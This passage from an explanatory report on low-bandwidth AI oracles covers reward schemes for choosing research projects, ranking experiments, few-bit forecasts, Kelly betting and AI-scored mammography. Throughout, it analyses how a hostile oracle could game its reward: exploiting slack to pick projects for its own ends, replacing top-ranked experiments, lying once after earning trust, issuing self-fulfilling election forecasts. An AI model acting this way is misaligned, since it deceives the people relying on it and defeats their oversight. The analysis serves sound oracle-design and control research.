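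The oracle can't write the repair either. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues used could suggest correct fixes for about 76% of the mistakes it identified. People can often correct a wrong reference or a missing minus sign in a minute, so they lose little by doing it themselves. For a harder repair, engineers could write four versions of a software patch and ask the oracle to choose one, which takes 2 bits. They can test whether each patch fixes the known bug, but if they also want the oracle to confirm that the patch adds no new bugs, they are again asking for an all-clear.

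## Choosing which projects and experiments to pursue

A funder may wait years to find out whether a research project was worth the money, whereas a programmer can check a reported bug in an hour. In an example Armstrong gave when he announced the 2019 contest, people have a million possible AI safety projects and don't know which would do best. The oracle uses 20 bits to name a team, A. People pick a second team, B, at random, fund both, and reward the oracle if they judge a year later that A did better.

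If each project cost $500,000, funding all of them would cost $500 billion, while this test would cost $1 million.

### Why people fund a random project too

Half of that million goes to a project that nobody chose on merit. Suppose people funded only team A, and the judges gave its work 7 out of 10. The oracle might have chosen well, the judges might have been generous, or a new technique might have made it an easy year for every team. Generous judges or a new technique would help team B as much as team A, so their effects mostly cancel out when the judges compare the two. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave a similar reason in 2017, for a list of projects in machine learning, biotechnology and economics. They allowed the judges' assessment to be entirely subjective, so people don't have to define success beforehand.

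Team B's project also has to be chosen at random. If the oracle could predict which project people would compare with its pick, any better project would earn the full reward, and the reward would not favor the best one. With a random rival, each step up the ranking adds one more project that the pick would beat, which raises its chance of winning.

By the formula from Plan Criticism, the 10,000th best project on a list of a million beats a random one 99% of the time. A hostile oracle could therefore choose any of the top 10,000 projects for its own reasons and lose at most 1% of its reward. That choice gives it about 13 bits of influence.

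In the contest example, the oracle is rewarded for winning. In the 2017 version, its reward depends on how much better its project did, which can favour a different project. Suppose a typical project produces one unit of useful work, a reliable one always produces two, and a long shot has a 10% chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing. An oracle rewarded for winning names the reliable project, because it always beats a typical one and the long shot does so one time in ten. An oracle rewarded by the margin names the long shot, because its average reward is 9 for the long shot and 1 for the reliable project.

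If most of the value of research comes from a few large successes, people should want the oracle to choose long shots. But they would then have to score how much better one project turned out than another, and a judge who mistook a worthless result for a breakthrough would give the oracle as much reward as it would get for 99 ordinary wins.

A funder who already has expert reviewers needs to compare the oracle's pick with a random project and with the reviewers' favourite. If the oracle's picks and the reviewers' picks both beat random projects 15 times out of 20, the oracle saves the reviewers some time but doesn't choose better than they do.

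The oracle's answer can also be self-fulfilling, because a team that knows it was picked out of a million may find it easier to recruit good people and raise money. Armstrong avoids this with a counterfactual oracle, which is asked which team would most consistently beat the others if nobody read the answer. On the rare occasions when nobody does read it, people fund two random teams and compare them. But a random draw from a million teams would almost never include the team the oracle had named, so the oracle would hardly ever get direct feedback on its choice.

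### Ranking a million experiments

Another contest entry hides the oracle's preferences until people have finished judging. The oracle ranks a million experiments by how much practical knowledge people would gain from each one alone. A full ranking takes log2(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million, as much as 770 pages of text. People never see it. It goes to a simple program, which works as follows:

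1. It picks three of the experiments at random and tells people which three.
2. It stores the oracle's order for those three and the names of the oracle's top ten, shuffled.
3. It deletes everything else.

People run the three experiments, and independent experts rank them by how much practical knowledge each produced. The program shows people what it stored only after the experts have finished ranking. The oracle gets a positive score if it ranked the three in the same order as the experts.

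Choosing ten experiments from a million takes about 177.5 bits, and ordering three takes 2.6 more. People therefore see about 180 bits, as much as 22 characters of text. Shuffling the top ten prevents the oracle from sending another 22 bits through their order.

The experiments come before the ranking for the same reason that Overlooked Comment hides the oracle's pick from the judges. People who knew which experiment the oracle had ranked first might run it with more care, and the oracle could anticipate this and favour experiments that benefit most from extra attention. According to the entry, a simpler design that compares one of the oracle's top ten with one of the rest would have this problem.

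Since the program picks the three experiments at random, people could run them before turning the oracle on, as long as they kept the results from it. The entrant thought this might matter if the oracle doubted that people would run any experiments once they had its answer.

A random order matches the experts' order one time in six, so people need many rounds to tell a good oracle from a lucky one. Random orders would match in at least 8 of 20 rounds only about 1% of the time, so that many matches would probably not be luck, but running 20 rounds takes 60 experiments.

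A more serious weakness is that the score depends almost entirely on how the oracle orders ordinary experiments, while people act on the top ten. Three random picks from a million include one of the top ten only about 3 times in 100,000. A hostile oracle could replace the ten best experiments with ten that suited its own purposes, and this could affect its score in at most one round out of about 16,700.

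People could fix this by having the program draw one of the three experiments from the top ten and the other two from the rest, without revealing which one came from the top ten. Every round would then test the top of the ranking. But people would have to wait for the ranking before running any experiments.

### How well AI models predict results

To rank experiments, an oracle has to predict roughly how they will turn out. AI models' ability to do this varies widely between fields.

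In an early test, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* reports that the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

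*Nature* published a later version of this study in July 2026. The predictions also held up for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory alone can't explain them. The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz, and human forecasters made the same mistake. If the model exaggerates every effect by the same proportion, it can still identify the largest effect on a list. The predictions were much less accurate for 15 large field studies, which is a more serious problem.

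*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments done in everyday settings. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of 319 published experiments, but it did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside Western countries. Because the experiments were already published, some may have been described in the model's training data.

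Experimental outcomes in natural science have been harder to predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), current models without web access predicted between 14% and 26% of outcomes correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They got 80% right on the questions they rated most predictable and 5% on those they rated least predictable, while the models' own ratings were not a reliable guide to their accuracy. A funder could act on the experts' confident predictions and run experiments to settle the rest, but would have no good way to tell which of the models' predictions to act on.

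In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started with working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. They had AI models propose 288 changes to these programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it. They then ran each change and asked five models to predict the new score from the description and the code. 269 of the changes produced usable results.

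Predictions from the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation in outcomes, and those from the weakest, Kimi K3, explained 13%. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. Its predictions explained 94% of the variation for a program that detects toxic comments but only 39% for one that identifies dog breeds. The researchers ran each change only once, so some of the apparent error may be random variation in the results. They didn't test human experts.

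An oracle that ranked changes to the dog-breed program by Opus 5.5's predictions would have put one of the better ones near the bottom. The researchers had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for changes that would make the program worse, and it suggested making one setting ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would lower the score by 1.3 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.0.

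*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can predict which of two research ideas works better, a question that one bit can answer. The researchers collected 1,585 such pairs and had 25 experts judge 45 of the harder ones. Each expert prediction came from a group of five, who together spent more than 45 minutes on it, so an oracle that only matched the experts could still save a lot of expert time. Bansal and colleagues review several such studies and report that models choose the better of two machine-learning programs more often than chance, though far from perfectly. For research ideas, models did best when trained on past outcomes.

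### Whether better predictions lead to better choices

Bansal and colleagues used a formula to estimate how much their models' predictions would help people choose ideas. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first will on average achieve √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea, where R² is the share of variation in outcomes that the model explains. For Opus 5.5, √0.49 = 0.70, so its top pick would achieve about 70% of the possible gain. Kimi K3's would achieve 36%. The researchers didn't test these estimates by having the models choose ideas and comparing the choices with random ones.

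*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the results of choices about which experiments to run. Models made these choices for eight AI research problems, and a separate AI programmer, the same for every model, wrote the code. 24 human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same programmer and the same 40 hours on a powerful chip. The best human attempt on each problem set the standard. Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing time, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4 times. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

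These models had more freedom than a low-bandwidth oracle because they described their experiments in ordinary text, but they may not have needed all of it. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. If people listed 200 known methods, an oracle could choose three of them with about 20 bits, although people would still have to work out how to combine them.

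Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better predictions should lead to better choices, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to spend computing time on the experiment. In a separate test, they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest guess is that an experiment will score the same as the one before it. Models have closed about half the gap between that guess's error and the smallest error that random variation allows.

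The models' prediction errors have fallen steadily since 2024, while their efficiency in choosing experiments doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Something other than prediction probably explains much of that acceleration.

In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions before it saw the results, and it was 1.38 times as efficient as before. But the uncertainty range, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The model also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from better predictions.

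None of these tests shows that better predictions lead to better choices of project. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their models the problems and acknowledge that they didn't test whether models can pick problems worth solving, which is what Armstrong's funder needs. A small version of his example could test this directly. A model would choose from 100 real proposals, people would fund its picks and some random ones, and a year later judges would compare the projects without knowing which ones the model had picked.

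### Finding an antibiotic in a list

In drug research, people can often test a choice quickly. In 2020, Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of how well 2,335 molecules stopped the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. They then used it to score molecules it hadn't seen, including those in the Drug Repurposing Hub, which had 6,111 compounds according to the review *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design*.

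*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* describes how the researchers ranked the molecules by score and then narrowed them down by chemical structure and availability. This led them to halicin, a known molecule that blocks an enzyme. It stopped *E. coli* in a different way from conventional antibiotics and worked in mice infected with two other dangerous bacteria.

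Naming one compound out of 6,111 takes about 13 bits. People applied their own filters, so the network supplied only some of those bits. They didn't need to trust its scores, because a laboratory test showed whether the molecule worked.

The researchers also applied the network to more than 107 million molecules in ZINC15, a chemical database. *Revolutionizing microbial treasure troves* reports that they tested 23 of them and found 8 new antibacterial compounds. Two of the eight worked well against a broad range of bacteria, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*. Naming one of 107 million molecules takes about 27 bits, and naming a set of 23 takes about 540.

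To measure how much the network helped, we need to know how many random molecules would have worked. *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* counts 120 positives in a training set of 2,560 compounds, a slightly larger total than other accounts give. At that rate of about 5%, 23 random picks would include about one that worked, while eight of the network's 23 picks did. Random picks from the database would probably have done even worse, since researchers have good reason to include known antibiotics in a training set.

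The network helped much more with the longer list of 107 million molecules. A laboratory that could test 10,000 molecules a day could test the whole Hub in a day, but would need 29 years for the longer list.

In 2025 researchers used AI to design new antibacterial molecules, which they could not have found by choosing from a list of existing ones. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology*, a 2020 review, described such design as in many ways the most exciting possibility of the new methods, because it can find useful molecules that appear in no database.

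An AI that designs molecules has to be able to write down any molecule. Halicin's full chemical name has 63 characters, or about 500 bits, while picking halicin from the Drug Repurposing Hub takes 13 bits. An AI that can write any name of that length could also write the name of a new poison.

People could instead have a simple program list every possible molecule up to a certain size and let the oracle choose from that list. The answer would still be short, and it could be a molecule nobody had ever made. But the list would include poisons, and nobody could check billions of unknown molecules for safety. People already know a good deal about the compounds in the Hub, so they can judge in advance whether they would accept whichever one the oracle chose.

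### How the list and the judges limit the gain

The formula from Bansal and colleagues also shows how much a longer list helps. The last two columns of the table assume that the values of research projects follow a bell curve and that the oracle's pick captures 70% of the possible gain. They give the expected value of the best project and of the oracle's pick, in standard deviations above the average project.

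| Projects on the list | Bits | Best project | Oracle's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

Going from a thousand projects to a million doubles the number of bits in the oracle's answer but improves its pick by only about 50%. It also makes the list much harder to check. Reading a million proposals at ten minutes each would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

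A shorter list of better proposals can do almost as well. Suppose a funder collects 16 proposals that average two standard deviations above the mean of the million and vary as much as the million do. The oracle's pick would be 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 standard deviations above the mean of the million, compared with 3.4 for a pick from the million. The funder would need 4 bits from the oracle instead of 20 and could read every proposal in an afternoon.

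The gain also depends on how much the projects differ. If one standard deviation in project value is $100,000, the oracle's pick from a million projects is worth $340,000 more than an average project. If it is $10,000, the pick is worth $34,000 more, which may not justify paying for a random rival. Most of the changes that Bansal and colleagues tested had a modest effect on the score, so choosing well among them would have gained little.

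The values of real projects may not follow a bell curve. If a few projects are worth hundreds of times the average, a long list is worth much more than the table suggests, but only if the oracle can recognise them. All five models in that study underestimated large changes. This wouldn't matter if they still ranked the largest changes first, but the dog-breed example shows that they don't always.

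As in Plan Criticism, the oracle scores higher by naming a project that will look impressive to the judges than by naming a more valuable one that will look dull. Funding a random project for comparison doesn't correct this, because the judges apply the same taste to both, and the impressive project will usually win. People could therefore run the test 20 times and wrongly conclude that the oracle is excellent.

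People can reduce this problem by telling the oracle exactly how they will measure success, but then they need a good measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of their problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although the drop could be due to chance with so few problems. Most decisions about which project to fund are closer to the version with hidden scoring, since nobody has a formula for the value of research on AI safety.

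The judges could also wait longer before deciding, but that would make each episode longer. If they waited five years, people would see the results of only two answers in a decade.

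## Estimating probabilities in a few bits

People may wait years to judge one research project, but they can check hundreds of forecasts a year against what happened. A forecast is often a single probability, and four bits are precise enough to state it for most purposes.

### What rounding costs

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

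If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from the event's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can remove. The second is how much stating *q* instead of *p* raises the average score. A forecaster who wants the lowest average score should therefore state *p*, or the value on the list closest to it.

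To make a 4-bit list, we can divide the range from 0% to 100% into 16 equal bands and use the middle of each: 3.1%, 9.4%, 15.6% and so on up to 96.9%. Every probability is within 1/32 of one of these levels, so the squared rounding error is at most (1/32)², or about 0.001. The last column of the table assumes that all probabilities are equally common.

| Bits | Levels | Largest cost | Average cost |
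|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

These losses in accuracy are small compared with the differences between forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people with exceptional records, known as superforecasters, compared their forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the betting site Polymarket. It reported in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. That gap is 15 times the largest loss from 4-bit rounding.

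The accuracy lost to rounding is also small compared with AI's recent progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.117 for a leading model from October 2024 and 0.102 for one a year later, where lower is better. At that rate, about eight days of progress improves the score by as much as 4-bit rounding worsens it on average.

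Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests between AI systems and people, tells its own bots to end their answers with a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, which takes about 6.7 bits. The bots first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about. A low-bandwidth oracle could do the same work inside its box and release only the percentage.

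### Risks of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing next year, and a failure would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $100,000. Rounding the probability to the nearest of the 16 levels, 3.1%, would put the expected loss at $31 million. A town that believed this figure might spend $5 million on protection worth at most $100,000. Yet the rounding adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score.

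Including 0% on the list creates the opposite problem. If the 16 levels run evenly from 0% to 100%, the oracle will also round a 1% risk to zero, and the town will ignore an expected loss of $10 million.

Spacing the levels by a constant ratio avoids both errors. Sixteen levels can cover probabilities from one in a million to one in two if each is 2.4 times the one before. The oracle would then put the dam's risk at about 1 in 12,600, and rounding would never change a risk within that range by more than a factor of 1.6. But this list would be useless for a close election, because its top three levels are 9%, 21% and 50%, so whoever writes the list needs to know roughly how likely the event is before asking.

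The Brier score also gives the oracle almost no reason to be accurate about rare events. If it says a dam's annual risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000, it loses less than a millionth of a point on average. People could detect the error by watching 1,000 similar dams for ten years, because they would expect one failure at the lower risk and ten at the higher one.

### The earthquake question

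People often need to know only whether a risk is high enough to act on. If evacuating a town costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm in an earthquake, evacuating is worthwhile when the probability of an earthquake exceeds 10/200, or 5%.

For the 2019 contest's yes/no question about earthquakes, people choose a threshold of this kind, *p*, before they ask. If the oracle answers no, or doesn't answer in time, they shut it down without a reward. If it answers yes, they wait until the period ends, and its reward is 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happened and −1 if it didn't.

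If the oracle puts the probability at *b*, its average reward for a yes is

b(1/p − 1) − (1 − b) = b/p − 1

The average score for answering yes is positive only when the oracle's probability *b* is greater than the threshold *p*. With a threshold of 5%, a correct yes earns 19 and a wrong one loses 1. If the oracle's probability is 10%, yes earns 1 on average, so the oracle does better to say yes. If it is 2%, yes loses 0.6 on average, so the oracle does better to say no.

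For this town, the single bit is as useful as the exact probability, since knowing whether the risk is 7% or 12% wouldn't change the decision. A nuclear plant that should shut down at a 0.1% risk would have to ask a separate question using that threshold. People with many different thresholds could ask four such questions, each halving the remaining range, to place the risk in one of 16 bands.

An oracle also loses a lot of reward if it hides a serious danger. It loses only 0.2 by saying no when it puts the risk at 6%, but 17 when it puts the risk at 90%. In Plan Criticism, an oracle could hide a fatal flaw and lose almost no reward.

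If every yes comes with a true risk of 10%, there is a 12% chance that no earthquake follows any of 20 yeses, so testing the oracle would be slow. Nobody can yet predict large earthquakes reliably, so an oracle might also say no almost every time. The same question about river floods would produce more useful answers and let people test them sooner.

### What a private tip is worth

Answering yes to the earthquake question is like staking 1 on a bet that returns 1/*p* if it wins. These odds would be fair if the probability were exactly *p*. John Kelly used bets like this to put a money value on information.

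Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before anyone else knows them. The teams are evenly matched, so other people will bet with him at even money. If the wire is always right, he can stake everything on each game, and each one-bit report doubles his money. After ten games he has 1,024 times as much as he started with.

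Now suppose the wire is right 90% of the time. If the gambler still stakes everything, his average fortune after 20 games is about 127,000 times his starting money, but he has an 88% chance of being broke. Kelly therefore had him stake a fixed fraction *f* of his money on every game. If each tip is right with probability *q*, his long-run growth in doublings per bet is

G = q log2(1 + f) + (1 − q) log2(1 − f)

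The gambler's money grows fastest when he stakes a fraction f = 2q − 1 of it on each bet, where q is the probability that the tip is right. The growth rate is then 1 + q log2(q) + (1 − q) log2(1 − q) doublings per bet. If the tip is right 90% of the time, he should stake 80% of his money, and the growth rate is 0.53. If he wins nine of ten bets, he multiplies his money by 1.8 nine times and by 0.2 once, and ends up with about 40 times what he started with.

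That growth rate equals the information in an answer that is right 90% of the time, by the formula we used for binary search with random errors. Kelly proved more generally that if the odds are fair and the bookmaker takes no cut, the best possible growth rate equals the rate at which the tips carry information. With 16 equally matched horses, a reliable 4-bit tip can multiply a gambler's money by 16 in one race, which is four doublings.

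The value falls quickly as the tips become less accurate:

| Tip is right | Best stake | Doublings per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 2 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 | 5 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 138 |

The gambler has to know how accurate the tips are. If he believes they are right 90% of the time but they are right only 60% of the time, he will stake 80% of his money on each bet, and his money will shrink by about a quarter per bet in the long run. A hostile oracle could do more damage by answering correctly until he was rich and then lying once, which would cost him 80% of his money.

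Exponential growth also depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should bet the whole dollar, and at even odds a tip that is right 90% of the time then earns him 80 cents a week on average. The same one-bit tip is worth far more to someone who can bet a thousand times as much.

### The size of the market

A gambler can't keep doubling their money for long, because they can win only what other people are willing to lose. Thirty doublings would turn $100 into $107 billion.

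Suppose people have bet $1 million on each of two teams, and everyone who backed the winner shares the whole pool in proportion to their bets. A gambler who knows the result and bets $100,000 on the winner makes a profit of about $91,000. If he bets $1 million, he makes $500,000, and if he bets $10 million, he makes about $909,000. However much he bets, he can't make more than the $1 million that others bet on the losing team. If several people have the same tip, they share that money.

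Bookmakers also take a cut. If a winning $1 bet returns $1.90 instead of $2, tips have to be right more than 52.6% of the time for the bettor to profit.

Prediction markets, where people bet on news events, give some idea of what good forecasts can earn. One of the developers of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is almost 16 doublings, which a gambler whose tips are right 90% of the time would expect to reach in about 30 bets. But it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so most forecasters should expect much less. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June 2026 and had gained 6% by September.

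### AI systems against expert forecasters

An oracle's betting tips are valuable only if its estimates are more accurate than those of the people on the other side of the bet. AI systems have recently become nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters, although most of the evidence is about events a few months ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems with questions about future events. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases of economic, financial and conflict statistics.

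The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The institute later estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, uses several models to break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and combine the forecasts. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimates that if Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a result like the one it got would occur by chance 41% of the time. For systems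 from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no named system had done before.

These results come from an indirect comparison. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and the institute adjusted for the difficulty of different questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

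Good Judgment, whose business depends on superforecasters, raised further objections in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It complained that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, and pointed out that AI developers now know where the database questions come from and can train their systems for them.

Systems can also score well on market questions by copying the market price. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading methods on 400 ForecastBench questions with a simple baseline that used the crowd's estimate for market questions and past frequencies for the others. It reports that only its own method beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin. An oracle that repeats the market price can have an excellent Brier score and still be worthless to Kelly's gambler, because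 everyone else can see the price too.

Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions by giving its bots and its ten professional forecasters, called Pros, the same ones. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the spring of 2026 there were 99 shared questions, on topics such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the Pros' combined forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question for each season, where 0 means that the two teams did equally well and a negative number means that the Pros did better:

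| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead in each of the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. But in the spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, and in the summer four of them did. Good Judgment argued in *Not So Fast* that the Pros had been beating AI systems by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in either season of 2026.

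On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, for the first time. The AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to the Hindustan Times, the people who enter aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, and the contest covers only about four months, while many institutions need forecasts for years ahead.

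AI forecasts are also faster and far cheaper. According to the same article, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. People could therefore afford to test an oracle on hundreds of questions before relying on it.

People could also ask several oracles and use a simple program to find the median answer. In the spring, Metaculus's best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Five good oracles answering in 4 bits each would produce only 20 bits, which the program could reduce to a single 4-bit answer.

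According to the Hindustan Times article, explanations help AI forecasters persuade decision-makers. A low-bandwidth oracle can't give explanations, so people have to judge its estimates by its record.

Forecasts are most useful for choosing between actions, which means answering conditional questions such as "if X happens, how likely is Y?" AI systems have been weaker at these. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

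Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose people ask how likely deaths are if a city orders an evacuation. The answer might be 30%, compared with 1% if it doesn't, because cities order evacuations when a disaster is coming. Someone who mistook this difference for the effect of the order would conclude that evacuating causes deaths. To guide the decision, the oracle has to forecast what would happen if people chose the action regardless of the danger, and people can test such forecasts only by sometimes choosing at random.

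### Scoring mammograms from 1 to 10

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether a few-bit risk score from an AI program could be used to decide which scans needed a second reader.

The trial took place at four screening sites in southwest Sweden, according to Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. The program gave each scan in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. Choosing among ten scores takes 3.3 bits, but deciding whether to use a second reader took only one bit.

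An analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The difference was just short of statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, while doing 44% less reading. If two radiologists each read the same 1,000 scans, they make 2,000 readings, so a 44% cut leaves 1,120. That suggests only about one scan in eight went to a second reader.

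The researchers then had to wait to learn how many cancers each group's screening had missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the results ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

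Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Those percentages may exaggerate the benefit. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. The rest of the extra cancers may have been ones that the next round of screening would have caught, or that would never have harmed anyone. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thought the benefit was real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

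The AI gave each scan a score and also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The saving in work must come mainly from the score, which determined how many radiologists read each scan. The extra cancers found may be due more to the marks, because most scans in the AI group had fewer readers than usual.

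Even with the marks, the program's output is short. If we divide each of a woman's four images into 1,000 squares, marking one square takes about 12 bits. A score and two marks would take about 27 bits, and radiologists could check each mark by looking at that part of the image.

The design also limits the harm from a wrong score. In a Norwegian study of the same version of the program, 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10. Under the MASAI rule, one radiologist would still have read the scans of the other 13%. A hostile program could give a low score to a scan with an obvious tumour, but the tumour would go undetected only if the radiologist missed it too.

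### Forecasts that change what they predict

An oracle's mammogram score or earthquake forecast can't cause the tumour or earthquake it predicts. The contest entrant who proposed the earthquake question restricted it to disasters that the oracle's answer couldn't affect, such as volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. In the contest's rules, Armstrong called a low-bandwidth oracle's answer a "self-confirming prediction". Self-confirmation matters most when the people who hear the forecast also determine the outcome.

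Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election if nobody publishes a forecast, and each point above 50% in a published forecast adds 0.6 points to her chance, because donors and volunteers prefer to back a winner. If the oracle announces 50%, its average Brier score is 0.25. If it announces 97%, her chance rises to 78%. The forecast is then 19 points too high, but the average score improves to 0.21 because the outcome is less uncertain. An oracle that optimizes its Brier score will therefore announce 97% rather than 50%.

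In this example, the oracle does best by announcing 50% as long as each point in the forecast moves her chance by less than half a point. If each point moves her chance by more than that, the oracle does best by announcing the highest or lowest level on the list. Real forecasts probably move voters much less than this, but nobody can be sure in advance how closely people will follow an oracle with an excellent record. Shortening the answer to 4 bits doesn't help, since 97% is one of the 16 levels.

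The earthquake question's reward has the same weakness when people use it for elections. With a threshold of 5%, an oracle should say no about a candidate with a 4% chance of winning. But if a yes would raise her chance to 6%, the oracle earns more on average by saying yes.

Share prices are more of a problem than Kelly's baseball games because people who follow an oracle's stock tip push the price up, whereas a gambler who bets on a team may worsen the odds but doesn't change the score. The effect is larger for a small company, where a few buyers can move the price, than for one with billions of dollars of shares traded every day.

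People can reduce the problem by showing the forecast to fewer people, or remove it by using a counterfactual oracle. They can also ask about facts that are already fixed but not yet public. After a quarter ends and before Tesla reports its deliveries, a forecast of the total can move the company's share price but can't change how many cars Tesla delivered.

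## A few moves of advice in a chess game

Kelly's gambler gets a tip on every game he bets on, but a chess player might get help only once or twice in a game. In 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Keren measured how much such help improves a player's results. Keren had two equally strong copies of Stockfish, a leading chess program, play each other. A much stronger version could choose White's move a fixed number of times per game.

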